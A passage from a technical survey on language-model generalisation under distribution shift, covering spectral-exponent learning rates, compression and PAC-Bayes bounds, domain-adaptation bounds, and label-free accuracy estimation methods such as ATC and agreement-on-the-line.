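The highest learning rate is usually s = 5 times the base rate. With a base rate of 0.0005, matrices with exponents of 2, 3 and 4 get rates of 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.0025. Layers with high exponents get higher rates because they are thought to have learned less and to need larger steps. The method updates the ratios every 100 steps during the first 20% of training, after which the exponents are fairly stable. It moves gradually to each new rate. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer always get the highest rate.

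They pre-trained models on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and tested them on seven sets of commonsense and science questions:

| Weights | Training tokens | Perplexity, uniform rate | Perplexity, layerwise rates | Accuracy, uniform rate (%) | Accuracy, layerwise rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 47.09 | 49.02 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.70 | 8.67 | 51.16 | 51.86 |
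| 3 billion | 30 billion | 9.02 | 8.86 | 48.58 | 50.61 |

The benefit shrank with longer training, from a 1.8% improvement in perplexity at 20 billion tokens to 0.3% at 100 billion for the 1-billion-weight model. Much of the method's effect may therefore be faster learning, which matters less once a model trained without the method has had time to catch up. Developers now train models of this size on trillions of tokens.

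### Cause of the gain, or a guide to the right layers?

He and colleagues tested whether it matters which layers get the higher rates. They tried assigning the rates at random and reversing the rule, so that layers with low exponents got the largest steps. The table shows perplexity:

| Weights | Uniform rate | Random rates | Reversed rule | Layerwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 17.86 | 17.97 | 27.18 | 17.03 |
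| 350 million | 12.96 | 13.12 | 20.98 | 12.71 |
| 1 billion | 9.77 | 9.82 | 15.64 | 9.59 |

Unequal learning rates alone clearly don't help, so the exponent is useful for choosing where to raise them. But it may be useful mostly because it distinguishes types of layer. Attention matrices have lower exponents than feed-forward matrices throughout training, so a fixed rule that gives feed-forward matrices larger steps might work just as well. The reported tests do not include such a rule with the same average ratios. The high rate for the embedding layer, which He and colleagues found important, is already set by layer type.

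A simpler explanation for the reversed rule is that the exponent may help by identifying the layers that can tolerate large steps. Using the highest learning rate in every layer of the 1-billion-weight model gave a perplexity of 30.56, so some layers evidently cannot tolerate them.

The results for AlphaDecay support the same conclusion. On the 135-million-weight model, He and colleagues replaced the exponent with the size of the gradients or weights. The best of these alternatives achieved 60% to 83% of the exponent's improvement, depending on the base decay. How they computed α also mattered. At one setting, uniform decay gave a perplexity of 23.14. Choosing the cut-off that gave the best power-law fit lowered it only to 22.94, while always using the largest half of the eigenvalues lowered it to 22.59. If the true power-law exponent were what mattered, the more careful fit should have worked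 at least as well.

More equal exponents do not reliably mean a better model either. In runs of the layerwise method with different base rates, one 135-million-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.27 between its layers' exponents and a perplexity of 18.5. Another had a lower perplexity, 17.3, although its exponents were less equal (standard deviation 0.32).

The evidence favours using the exponent as a rough guide to which layers need different treatment. A direct test of causation would change a language model's exponents while keeping its learning rates and weight decay the same. The closest experiment so far used digit networks with fixed singular values and found no benefit from a healthy exponent.

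### Do zero-shot benchmarks test distribution shift?

The seven question sets in the layerwise experiments are better described as tests of transfer to new tasks than as tests of robustness. They are zero-shot, so the model gets no worked examples and no training on the task. Their multiple-choice format differs from that of most web pages, but their subjects, everyday situations and school science, are common on the web. He and colleagues do not measure how far the questions differ from the training text.

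A rise in accuracy could also come entirely from the lower loss on ordinary text. The two uniform-rate models with a billion weights allow a rough check of this. Between 20 and 100 billion tokens, loss fell by 0.116 and accuracy rose by 4.07 points, or about 0.35 points for each 0.01 of loss. At that rate, the layerwise method's 0.019 reduction in loss at 20 billion tokens would raise accuracy by about 0.7 points, but accuracy rose by 1.9. The extra 1.2 points or so may be a small improvement in effective robustness, but this estimate depends on a line through two models and a single run of each method.

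The gain also varied between benchmarks. At 20 billion tokens, the largest improvements were about 4 points on each of the two ARC sets, while the score on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, rose by only 0.4 points. At 100 billion tokens, the layerwise model did worse than the uniform one on the easier ARC set and on SIQA.

### Penalising the spectrum directly

Ordinary weight decay multiplies all of a matrix's singular values by the same factor, so the decay step itself leaves α unchanged. AlphaDecay can therefore change the exponents only through how later training responds. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) changes the spectrum directly by subtracting roughly the same amount from every singular value. If the singular values are 8 and 1, ordinary decay of 10% gives 7.2 and 0.9, which keeps their ratio at 8, while subtracting 0.5 from each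 gives 7.5 and 0.5, which raises the ratio to 15. Repeated subtraction pushes small singular values towards zero and concentrates the matrix in fewer directions.

The main benefit of spectral decay is easier compression. Andriianov and colleagues could compress a 500-million-weight model 1.89-fold after training with spectral decay, compared with 1.14-fold after ordinary decay, when they allowed validation loss to rise by up to 4%. However, strong spectral decay raised validation loss by 1.1% in a 257-million-weight model, while more than halving the effective number of directions per matrix.

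They also tested the method with wrong training labels, which is closer to a distribution shift because the relation between inputs and answers differs between training and testing. They fine-tuned BERT on four text-classification datasets after randomly replacing up to 60% of the training labels, then tested it on correct ones. Spectral decay gave higher average accuracy than a comparable ordinary penalty on every dataset and at every noise level, by up to 4.6 points. The test texts came from the same source as the training texts, so the result shows that the method limits memorisation of random errors, but not how it would handle new kinds of text.

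## Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a model's loss on new data from its training distribution. Sharpness and the spectral exponent, by contrast, only correlate with performance. For language models, the bound is far above the actual loss, and it is no longer guaranteed to hold when the distribution changes.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

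A model can fit its training data by luck, and this is more likely to happen when there are many models to choose from. Suppose 1,000 models guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one does. With 50 questions, the chance that any model gets a perfect score is less than one in a trillion. More data can therefore make up for a larger choice of models.

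There are only 2^L strings of L bits, so L bits can describe at most 2^L models. If one of these models fits far more examples than it has bits, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the model must do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. The basic bound is

loss on new data ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here Δ is the range of the loss, L is the length of the model's description in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

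The proof takes two steps:

1. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its training loss is more than t below its true average loss is at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²).
2. Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), so that models with shorter descriptions get more. If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²/Δ²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives the penalty in the bound.

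For one million bits, ten million documents and δ = 0.05, L ln 2 is about 693,000 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The penalty is √(693,000/20,000,000), or about 0.19 of the loss range. A model with a training error of 30% would have an error of at most 49% on new documents, with 95% confidence.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the score of random guessing. Storing 124 million weights at 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits, which raises the penalty for the same ten million documents to 8.3 times the loss range. This makes the bound vacuous, so it gives no information about whether the model generalises well or badly.

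### Bounds on whole documents

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language-model pre-training. One obstacle was that the usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true next token a probability close to zero. The paper therefore mixed each prediction p with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary, giving (1 − α)p + α/V, which limits the loss to log₂(V/α) bits.

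The other obstacle was the number of weights. Their method, SubLoRA, trains a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into LoRA matrices that are added to random starting weights. A random seed reproduces everything except the list, so only the list needs a long description. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These are the results in bits per token, for which a uniform guess scores 15.62:

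| Training method | Bound | Actual loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

A loss of 4.35 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 12.12 bits to choosing among about 4,450. The model with the best bound often writes ungrammatical text, while the ordinary model writes by far the best text but has a vacuous bound.

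### What a token-level bound guarantees

A corpus contains many more tokens than documents, so counting tokens as examples would make the penalty much smaller. But the tokens in a document depend on each other, and the basic bound requires independent examples. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, solved this by bounding a different quantity:

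1. Take each position in the training text and keep the preceding tokens of the document fixed.
2. Draw a new next token from the true distribution of text that could follow them.
3. Average the model's loss on these new tokens over all positions.

With probability 1 − δ, this average is no higher than the training loss plus a penalty of the same form as before, with n now the number of tokens. If the training text contains "She opened the door and saw a", the guarantee covers the other words that could have come next, but not sentences that begin differently, even if they come from the same source. The guarantee still extends beyond memorised text, because many contexts have several plausible continuations.

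With so many more examples, ordinary models could have non-vacuous bounds after quantisation alone. GPT-2 small had a bound of 7.61 bits on OpenWebText and still wrote fluent text. For comparison, the ordinary model of the same size in the document-level study had an actual loss of 4.35. The largest model was LLaMA2-70B. At 2 bits per weight, its bound was 6.14 bits on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, where a uniform guess scores 14.97. (The paper's main table gives 6.39, which seems to be the figure for the chat version.)

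These bounds apply to the quantised models and, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out, may not hold for the originals. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) extends a bound on a simplified model to the original by adding a term for the difference between the two models' losses.

### Shorter descriptions

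Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced the main part of the penalty. Let C be the model's description length per training token, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The earlier penalty grows with √C, while the main term of theirs grows with C, which is much smaller when C is well below 1. The new penalty is

C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + loss added by quantisation

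where Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, a model has 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, so C is about 1/9. The four terms are then about 1.22, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.10 nats, or 1.8 in total. The actual training loss is about 2 nats, which makes the bound about 3.8, and random guessing scores about 11.

The bound improved with model size on Pythia, a family of open models. Larger models had a lower training loss, were less affected by quantisation and had a smaller Σ. The bound's two largest terms did not shrink, because bits per weight and tokens per weight were fixed.

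*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by recording how it learned instead of listing its weights. A student model generates many batches of training text, and a teacher model, trained on real data, selects one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can generate the same batches, so the description only needs to record which ones the teacher selected. The number of bits this takes is roughly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, which measures how much they differ. For example, if the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%, recording the token itself takes 1 bit, but recording the selection takes only about 0.03 bits per token in a large batch.

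The descriptions came to about 1 bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight, and less for larger models. If Finzi and colleagues' other figures are kept the same, 1 bit per weight would reduce the penalty from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues' bounds were better than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that does no damage. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, so it also predicted overfitting. However, the bound applies to the student, not the teacher. Producing the description would also take far too much computation, although the proof only requires that it exists.

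A fine-tuned model is easier to describe briefly, because the pre-trained model is fixed in advance and only the change needs describing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses updates with as few as one trainable number. If that number takes 16 bits and there are 1,000 training problems, the basic penalty is only about 8 percentage points of accuracy. The bound requires that the pre-training data did not include the training problems, because otherwise the starting model would depend on them.

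Even short prompts can have vacuous bounds when data are scarce. Describing 100 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits, which gives a penalty of 0.74 with 1,000 examples. If plausible wording gets shorter descriptions, say 4 bits per token, the penalty falls to 0.37. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets non-vacuous bounds by using more informative priors, which shorten the descriptions of plausible prompts.

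### Does a tighter bound identify the better model?

The token-level bounds put the three GPT-2 models in exactly the wrong order. The table compares them with the original models' accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

| Model | Bound on OpenWebText (bits) | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 46.0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 8.50 | 55.5 |
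| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.47 | 60.1 |

For LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight, the bounds also rose with model size, from 4.28 for the 7-billion-weight model to 4.52 for 13 billion and 6.14 for 70 billion, although larger models had lower training losses. On 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty rises from about 0.06 of the loss range for the smallest model to about 0.20 for the largest, and this increase outweighs the largest model's better fit.

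Lotfi and colleagues describe their token-level bounds as predictive of performance on other tasks, but the correlations they report, 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity, are for an estimate of the quantity they bound rather than for the bound itself. They made the estimate by drawing new next tokens from LLaMA2-7B and measuring the loss of four GPT-2 models on them. These correlations show that a loss on text predicts performance across model sizes, as held-out loss also does.

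A better description of the models can correct the order in which the bound ranks them. When Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, both the bound and the test loss improved with size. This doesn't show that the bound can rank models of the same size that were trained differently, and it doesn't measure some differences between models. For instance, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the base models because chat training made them worse at predicting web text, which is not what people use them for.

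A held-out test is much more precise than a compression bound for choosing a model. A finished model doesn't depend on the test questions, so the penalty doesn't include its description length. With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is only 1.2 percentage points. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a model with billions of weights does not simply memorise its training data.

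### Why the guarantee ends when the distribution changes

The proof assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which people will use the model. If they don't, the bound doesn't guarantee performance in use, however short the model's description is.

The classifier in the earlier example judges film reviews only by their star ratings. If this rule takes 100 bits to describe and classifies a million training reviews without error, the basic bound limits its error on new reviews from the same website to 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Its error on the website with random ratings is still 50%. The two figures are compatible because the bound applies only to the first website, where it is tight.

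### The domain-adaptation bound

Extending a guarantee to new data requires extra terms for the difference between the two distributions. The standard domain-adaptation bound, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved for yes-or-no classification, is

target error ≤ source error + divergence + best joint error

The source is the training distribution and the target is the new one. The divergence is the most that the rate of disagreement between two models of the chosen type can change from source to target. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single model of that type can achieve.

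The bound follows from comparing our model with h*, the model with the lowest combined error on the source and target data. Whenever our model is wrong on the target data, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target can exceed their rate on the source by at most the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the models' errors and the divergence gives the bound.

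With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.30 and a best joint error of 4%, the target error is at most 39%. For text, the divergence is usually much larger. A large network can easily tell tweets from news articles, so there are probably two settings of its weights that disagree on, say, 2% of articles and 98% of tweets. The divergence is then at least 0.96 and the bound is vacuous, even if the features that identify a tweet, such as hashtags, have nothing to do with the task. Considering only simpler models would lower the divergence but might raise the best joint error.

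The terms are also hard to measure. Computing the divergence exactly would mean searching over every pair of models, although a classifier trained to tell source text from target text can give a rough estimate without task labels. The best joint error depends on the target labels. If every answer flips, which is an extreme concept shift, the divergence is zero but the best joint error is 100%, because each model's source and target errors add up to 100%.

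### From a bound to a training objective

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a random choice of models instead of a single one. Let P be a prior, a distribution over weights that researchers choose before seeing the data, and let Q be a posterior, usually the trained weights plus random noise. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is roughly

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

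If Q contains only one model, the KL divergence becomes its description length, L ln 2, which gives back the compression bound.

In fine-tuning, a natural prior is the pre-trained weights plus noise, as in *LENSLLM* (2025). If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in the prior and the posterior, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). With d = 1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the divergence is 50 and the penalty is about 0.05. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the divergence to 5,000 and the penalty to 0.50. More noise lowers the penalty but usually raises the training loss, unless the loss is flat around the fine-tuned weights. The bound is therefore lowest when fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance and ends in a flat region.

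Every term can be computed from the training data, so an optimiser can minimise the bound directly. *PAC-tuning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) did this for BERT and GPT-2 in two stages. The first stage minimised the training loss plus a PAC-Bayes penalty, and learned how much noise each weight could tolerate. The penalty stopped the models from fitting the data well, so the second stage dropped it and minimised only the training loss, while still adding the learned noise to the weights.

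They fine-tuned on 100 examples from each of five GLUE tasks and averaged over five random seeds. PAC-tuning raised BERT's average score from 0.533 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.573, and GPT-2's from 0.461 to 0.486. Half of BERT's gain came from CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the larger version of BERT, PAC-tuning improved the two tasks they tried by 1.6 and 0.4 points, but adding paraphrased training examples did better than PAC-tuning on one of them.

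These gains are weak evidence for the bound, because the final stage did not minimise it. They were also measured in-distribution, on each task's own development set. Staying close to the pre-trained weights might help a model keep its general abilities, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Noisy fine-tuning under shift

Bayesian fine-tuning uses a similar objective, the training loss plus a multiple of the KL divergence, but its main aim is to give better probabilities. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a noise level for each weight in one of the two LoRA matrices. The fine-tuned model then averages its predictions over several random draws of these weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) is another method of this kind.

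Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared BLoB and several other Bayesian methods with ordinary LoRA. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, all the methods had about the same accuracy. The Bayesian methods gave more reliable probabilities when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a finished model's confidence with a single number fitted on validation data, was often just as good.

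They also measured performance under shift by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights to answer questions about medical scans, then adding increasing amounts of noise to the test images. Accuracy fell sharply with every method. At the highest noise level, BLoB and most of the other Bayesian methods were much less confident in their wrong answers than ordinary LoRA was, though temperature scaling was again competitive. The benefit under shift was therefore mainly in the model's confidence, which can help users spot likely mistakes even when accuracy does not improve.

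## Predicting accuracy from unlabelled examples of the new distribution

Unlabelled examples from the new distribution show how a model behaves on the inputs it will receive. Its confidence and its agreement with other models can therefore vary with the shift, unlike the measures in the previous sections. Agreement has predicted the accuracy of older fine-tuned language models to within a few per cent, but there is much less evidence for current generative models. These methods all fail if a shift makes models confidently wrong in the same way.

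### What unlabelled examples can and cannot reveal

The two film-review classifiers from earlier, one using only the wording and the other only the star rating, both fit the training data perfectly. On the website with random ratings, however, they disagree on half of the reviews. We can count these disagreements without any labels. Exactly one model is wrong about each disputed review, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%, but the count doesn't show which model is wrong.

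*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proved that estimating accuracy without target labels is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about the shift. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses how such assumptions fail when the shift affects variables the model cannot observe. It proposes a bound on the worst plausible performance instead of a single estimate.

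### Average confidence and thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new examples. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on them, meaning, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

Garg et al. introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 80% of labelled ID examples. Its confidence is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55 on five ID examples, and 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.52 on five new ones. ATC then works as follows:

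1. Measure ID accuracy, which is 80%.
2. Choose a threshold that the same share of ID confidences exceed. Here 0.6 works, because four of the five are above it.
3. Count the share of new examples above the threshold. Three of five are, so the estimate is 60%.

Average confidence gives an estimate of 70% for the same examples. The difference of confidences method subtracts the fall in average confidence from ID accuracy. Average confidence fell from 78% to 70%, so this estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

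The share of examples above the threshold equals accuracy exactly when there are as many wrong answers above it as right answers below it. ATC sets the threshold so that these two numbers are equal on ID data, and it relies on them staying equal on the new data. If they do, the estimate is correct even when the model is overconfident. If wrong answers above the threshold rise to 25% of examples while right answers below it make up 5%, ATC overestimates accuracy by 20 points.

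Distribution shift can easily upset this balance. Training makes a model confident on inputs with features that predicted the answer in the training data, and those features may still be present after they stop being reliable. The classifier that uses star ratings would be as confident on the website with random ratings as on the original one, so all three methods would predict almost perfect accuracy when the true figure is 50%. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because developers fit the temperature on ID data.

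Garg et al. found ATC two to four times more accurate than earlier methods on datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, point out that a model under shift may confidently put nearly everything into a few classes. For image models, they found that measures combining confidence with the spread of predictions across classes generally worked better than confidence alone. These measures can mislead when the true answers are themselves spread very unevenly across classes.

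Generative models can also state their confidence in words, but these statements are often unreliable even without a deliberate shift. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Several scored worse on confidence than a calibrated random guesser, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Agreement on the line

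Researchers normally need OOD labels to fit the line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, as before. The intercept a and slope b are nearly the same as for accuracy, so researchers can fit them to the agreements, which need no labels. Suppose three models, A, B and C, agree this often:

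| Pair | ID agreement (%) | OOD agreement (%) | Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) | Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 65 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 86 | 71 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| B and C | 92 | 80 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The best-fitting line through the last two columns has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.3. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.724, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of about 77%. This method needs labels only to measure ID accuracy.

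Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement on the new data:

average Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) of the pair = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + b × [average Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)]

Suppose two models each have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 88% of ID examples. The line predicts they will agree on 74% of the new examples. If they agree on only 70%, ALine-D lowers the estimate of their average accuracy on the new examples from 77% to 73%. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's accuracy.

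Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts, almost all in images. For satellite images from later years, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. For tumour images from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² of 0.26 and 0.23). ALine-D's average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where accuracy followed a line, and about 5 points on the two where it didn't. ATC was nearly as accurate on most of the eight, but off by about 12 points on the other two. Other types of model, such as random forests, often had a different slope for agreement than for accuracy.

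The definition of agreement doesn't guarantee that the slopes match. If every model made the same mistakes, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore compare an image model with a separately trained outside model. Their method's average error over 18 test sets was 6.53 points, only slightly lower than the 6.72 points of the best existing method, which needs no outside model.

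### Fine-tuned models that make the same mistakes

Fine-tuned copies of one language model are at particular risk of sharing mistakes, because they start from the same pre-trained weights and may change little. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ. Each copy had a new output layer, or head, that turned the model's internal features into answers. The study either started the heads from different random weights, showed the training data in different orders, or gave each copy a different random 10% of the data.

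The language experiments covered two tasks. Models fine-tuned on SQuAD marked the answer to a question in a passage, and the shifted passages came from sources such as Amazon reviews and Reddit. Models fine-tuned on MNLI judged how two sentences relate, and SNLI was the shifted test set. The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so a 10% error on a score of 50 is 5 points.

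| Shift and model | Different heads | Different order | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to Amazon, GPT-2 Medium | 6.34 | 10.30 | 16.21 |
| SQuAD to Reddit, GPT-2 Medium | 3.48 | 9.59 | 13.94 |
| SQuAD to Amazon, OPT-125M | 6.54 | 11.37 | 11.15 |
| SQuAD to Amazon, BERT | 14.70 | 16.55 | 22.13 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 11.70 | 15.40 | 15.50 |

Using different heads gave the lowest error in every row, and the study concludes that only this method reliably produces enough diversity. With the other two methods, the models agreed too often on the new data, which pushed the agreement line towards the diagonal, where ID and OOD scores are equal. In the worked example, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.1 would raise the prediction from 77% to 88%.

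Different heads don't always give the best estimate. With GPT-2 Medium frozen and only its head trained on MNLI, different data gave an error of 5.3% on SNLI, against 5.9% for different heads. Different heads can also give a poor estimate, as they did for BERT, where the error was 14.70%.

Combining models with different pre-training also worked. Fine-tuned models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2 families all followed the same accuracy line. This is surprising because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pre-training data strongly affect how losses on different datasets are related. The study's suggested explanation is that the models' pre-training data were fairly similar.

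Using a varied collection of GPT, OPT and Llama models, the study then compared ALine-D with other methods. Raw agreement takes the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy. The errors are again percentages of the true score:

| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.61 | 19.06 | 30.94 | 9.18 | 26.56 |
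| Amazon | 3.61 | 24.35 | 34.93 | 7.31 | 26.46 |
| New York Times | 1.64 | 4.01 | 25.96 | 2.80 | 23.46 |
| New Wikipedia passages | 6.33 | 5.18 | 25.96 | 7.50 | 25.24 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.55 | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.90 | 6.30 | 3.80 | 8.40 | 2.50 |

ALine-D's advantage is clearest on Reddit and Amazon, where the shift is largest. Some of the confidence methods' error may come from the task, because these methods were designed for classification and the study had to combine separate probabilities for the first and last word of each answer.

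The main comparison left out shifts where agreement did not closely follow a line (R² of 0.95 or less). All 12 of these were image shifts, and ATC beat ALine-D on 11 of them. A user can check the fit without labels and switch to ATC if the fit is poor. A good fit isn't enough, however, because models trained on reordered data in the image experiments also produced a strong straight line, but with the wrong slope.

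### Agreement in generative models

Most current language models write their answers instead of choosing them with a separate head. The 2024 study also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write answers to SQuAD questions, and all three sources of diversity worked. With different starting weights, ALine-S's error was 13.9% on Amazon and 6.6% on Reddit, or about 3.5 and 1.7 points. The study suggests that choosing among all possible tokens creates enough diversity by itself. But when it tested pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-7B without fine-tuning, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so the method could not predict their performance.

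The study dates from 2024 and its largest models had only 7 billion weights, so its results may not apply to current models that have had extensive post-training. Newer work on generative models often uses agreement between several answers from one model instead. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used such agreement to calibrate reasoning models without labels. It calibrated on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested on problems in another. The calibration error, which measures the difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities. The method also did best when the kind of mathematics changed, and its advantage was clearest when the source of general questions changed.

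Repeated answers from one model can share a mistake, though. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared each model's answers to 100 trivia questions with three further answers per question from the same model. All three supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. The study is small and involves no distribution shift, but it shows that unanimous answers can be wrong. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found a related problem when estimating confidence from a model's record on similar past questions. When majority votes decided which past answers counted as correct, confidence in wrong majority answers rose by 0.13 to 0.25. Having an independent AI judge grade the past answers without the answer key worked almost as well as using true labels.

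### Predicting which answers are right

An estimate of average accuracy doesn't show which answers to check. Methods that score individual answers are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. A perfect ordering gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Because AUROC measures only the ordering, a method can have a perfect AUROC even if its average score is a poor estimate of accuracy. If every right answer scored 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, AUROC would be 1, but the average score would be above 0.8 even if nearly all the answers were wrong.

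Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's internal signals predict correctness better than its output probabilities when the prompt changes. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, looks for signals that cause the answer. In the two-name task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were at work and Anna gave someone a book, and must name Ben. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right name, here "second". The method then takes four steps:

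1. Collect ID prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a small part of the internal signals that carries the position. Copying this part from one prompt's run into another's should change the second answer in the way the hypothesis predicts.
3. For a new prompt, copy the same part into runs on several of the correctly answered prompts. If one of them names Carl and Dora, in that order, the model should now answer "Dora".
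4. Score the new answer by how consistently these runs give the expected result.

The idea is that a clearly computed position will work in any of these prompts, while a muddled one will not. The table shows AUROC in five of the ten shifted settings. The output-probability column gives the best of four versions. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the signals at the prompt's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones.

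| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in range, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Two names, names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

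Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings. In the city task, it was also less affected than output probabilities by a larger shift. With worked examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and both methods had an AUROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the AUROC of output probabilities fell to 0.739, while that of simulation stayed at 0.931.

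None of the methods needs labels from the new distribution, and output probabilities need labels only to tune the temperature. The probe needs examples of both correct and incorrect in-distribution answers, while simulation needs only correct ones. But simulation also requires access to the model's internal signals, several extra runs per answer and a hypothesis about how the model solves the task. Simulation's advantage was small on MMLU, whose subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

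The choice of shifts also favours simulation, because Huang and colleagues changed only features that shouldn't affect how the model solves the task. Checking whether the model was using its usual solution was therefore likely to work. Most of the results come from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### A test on code

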